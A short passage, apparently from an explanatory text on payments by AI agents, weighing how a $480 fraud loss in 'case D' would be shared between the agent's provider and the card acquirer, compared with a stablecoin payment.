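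If the agent in case D paid by card, two companies could have stopped the thief. The provider could have restricted the agent to approved shops, and the acquirer could have refused the thief a merchant account. Splitting the $480 equally, as the British banks do with fraud losses, would give both a reason to improve their controls. If the agent paid in stablecoin, there is no acquirer to share the loss, so the provider would owe all of it. It would then probably stop its agents from sending $480 to an unknown address without escrow.
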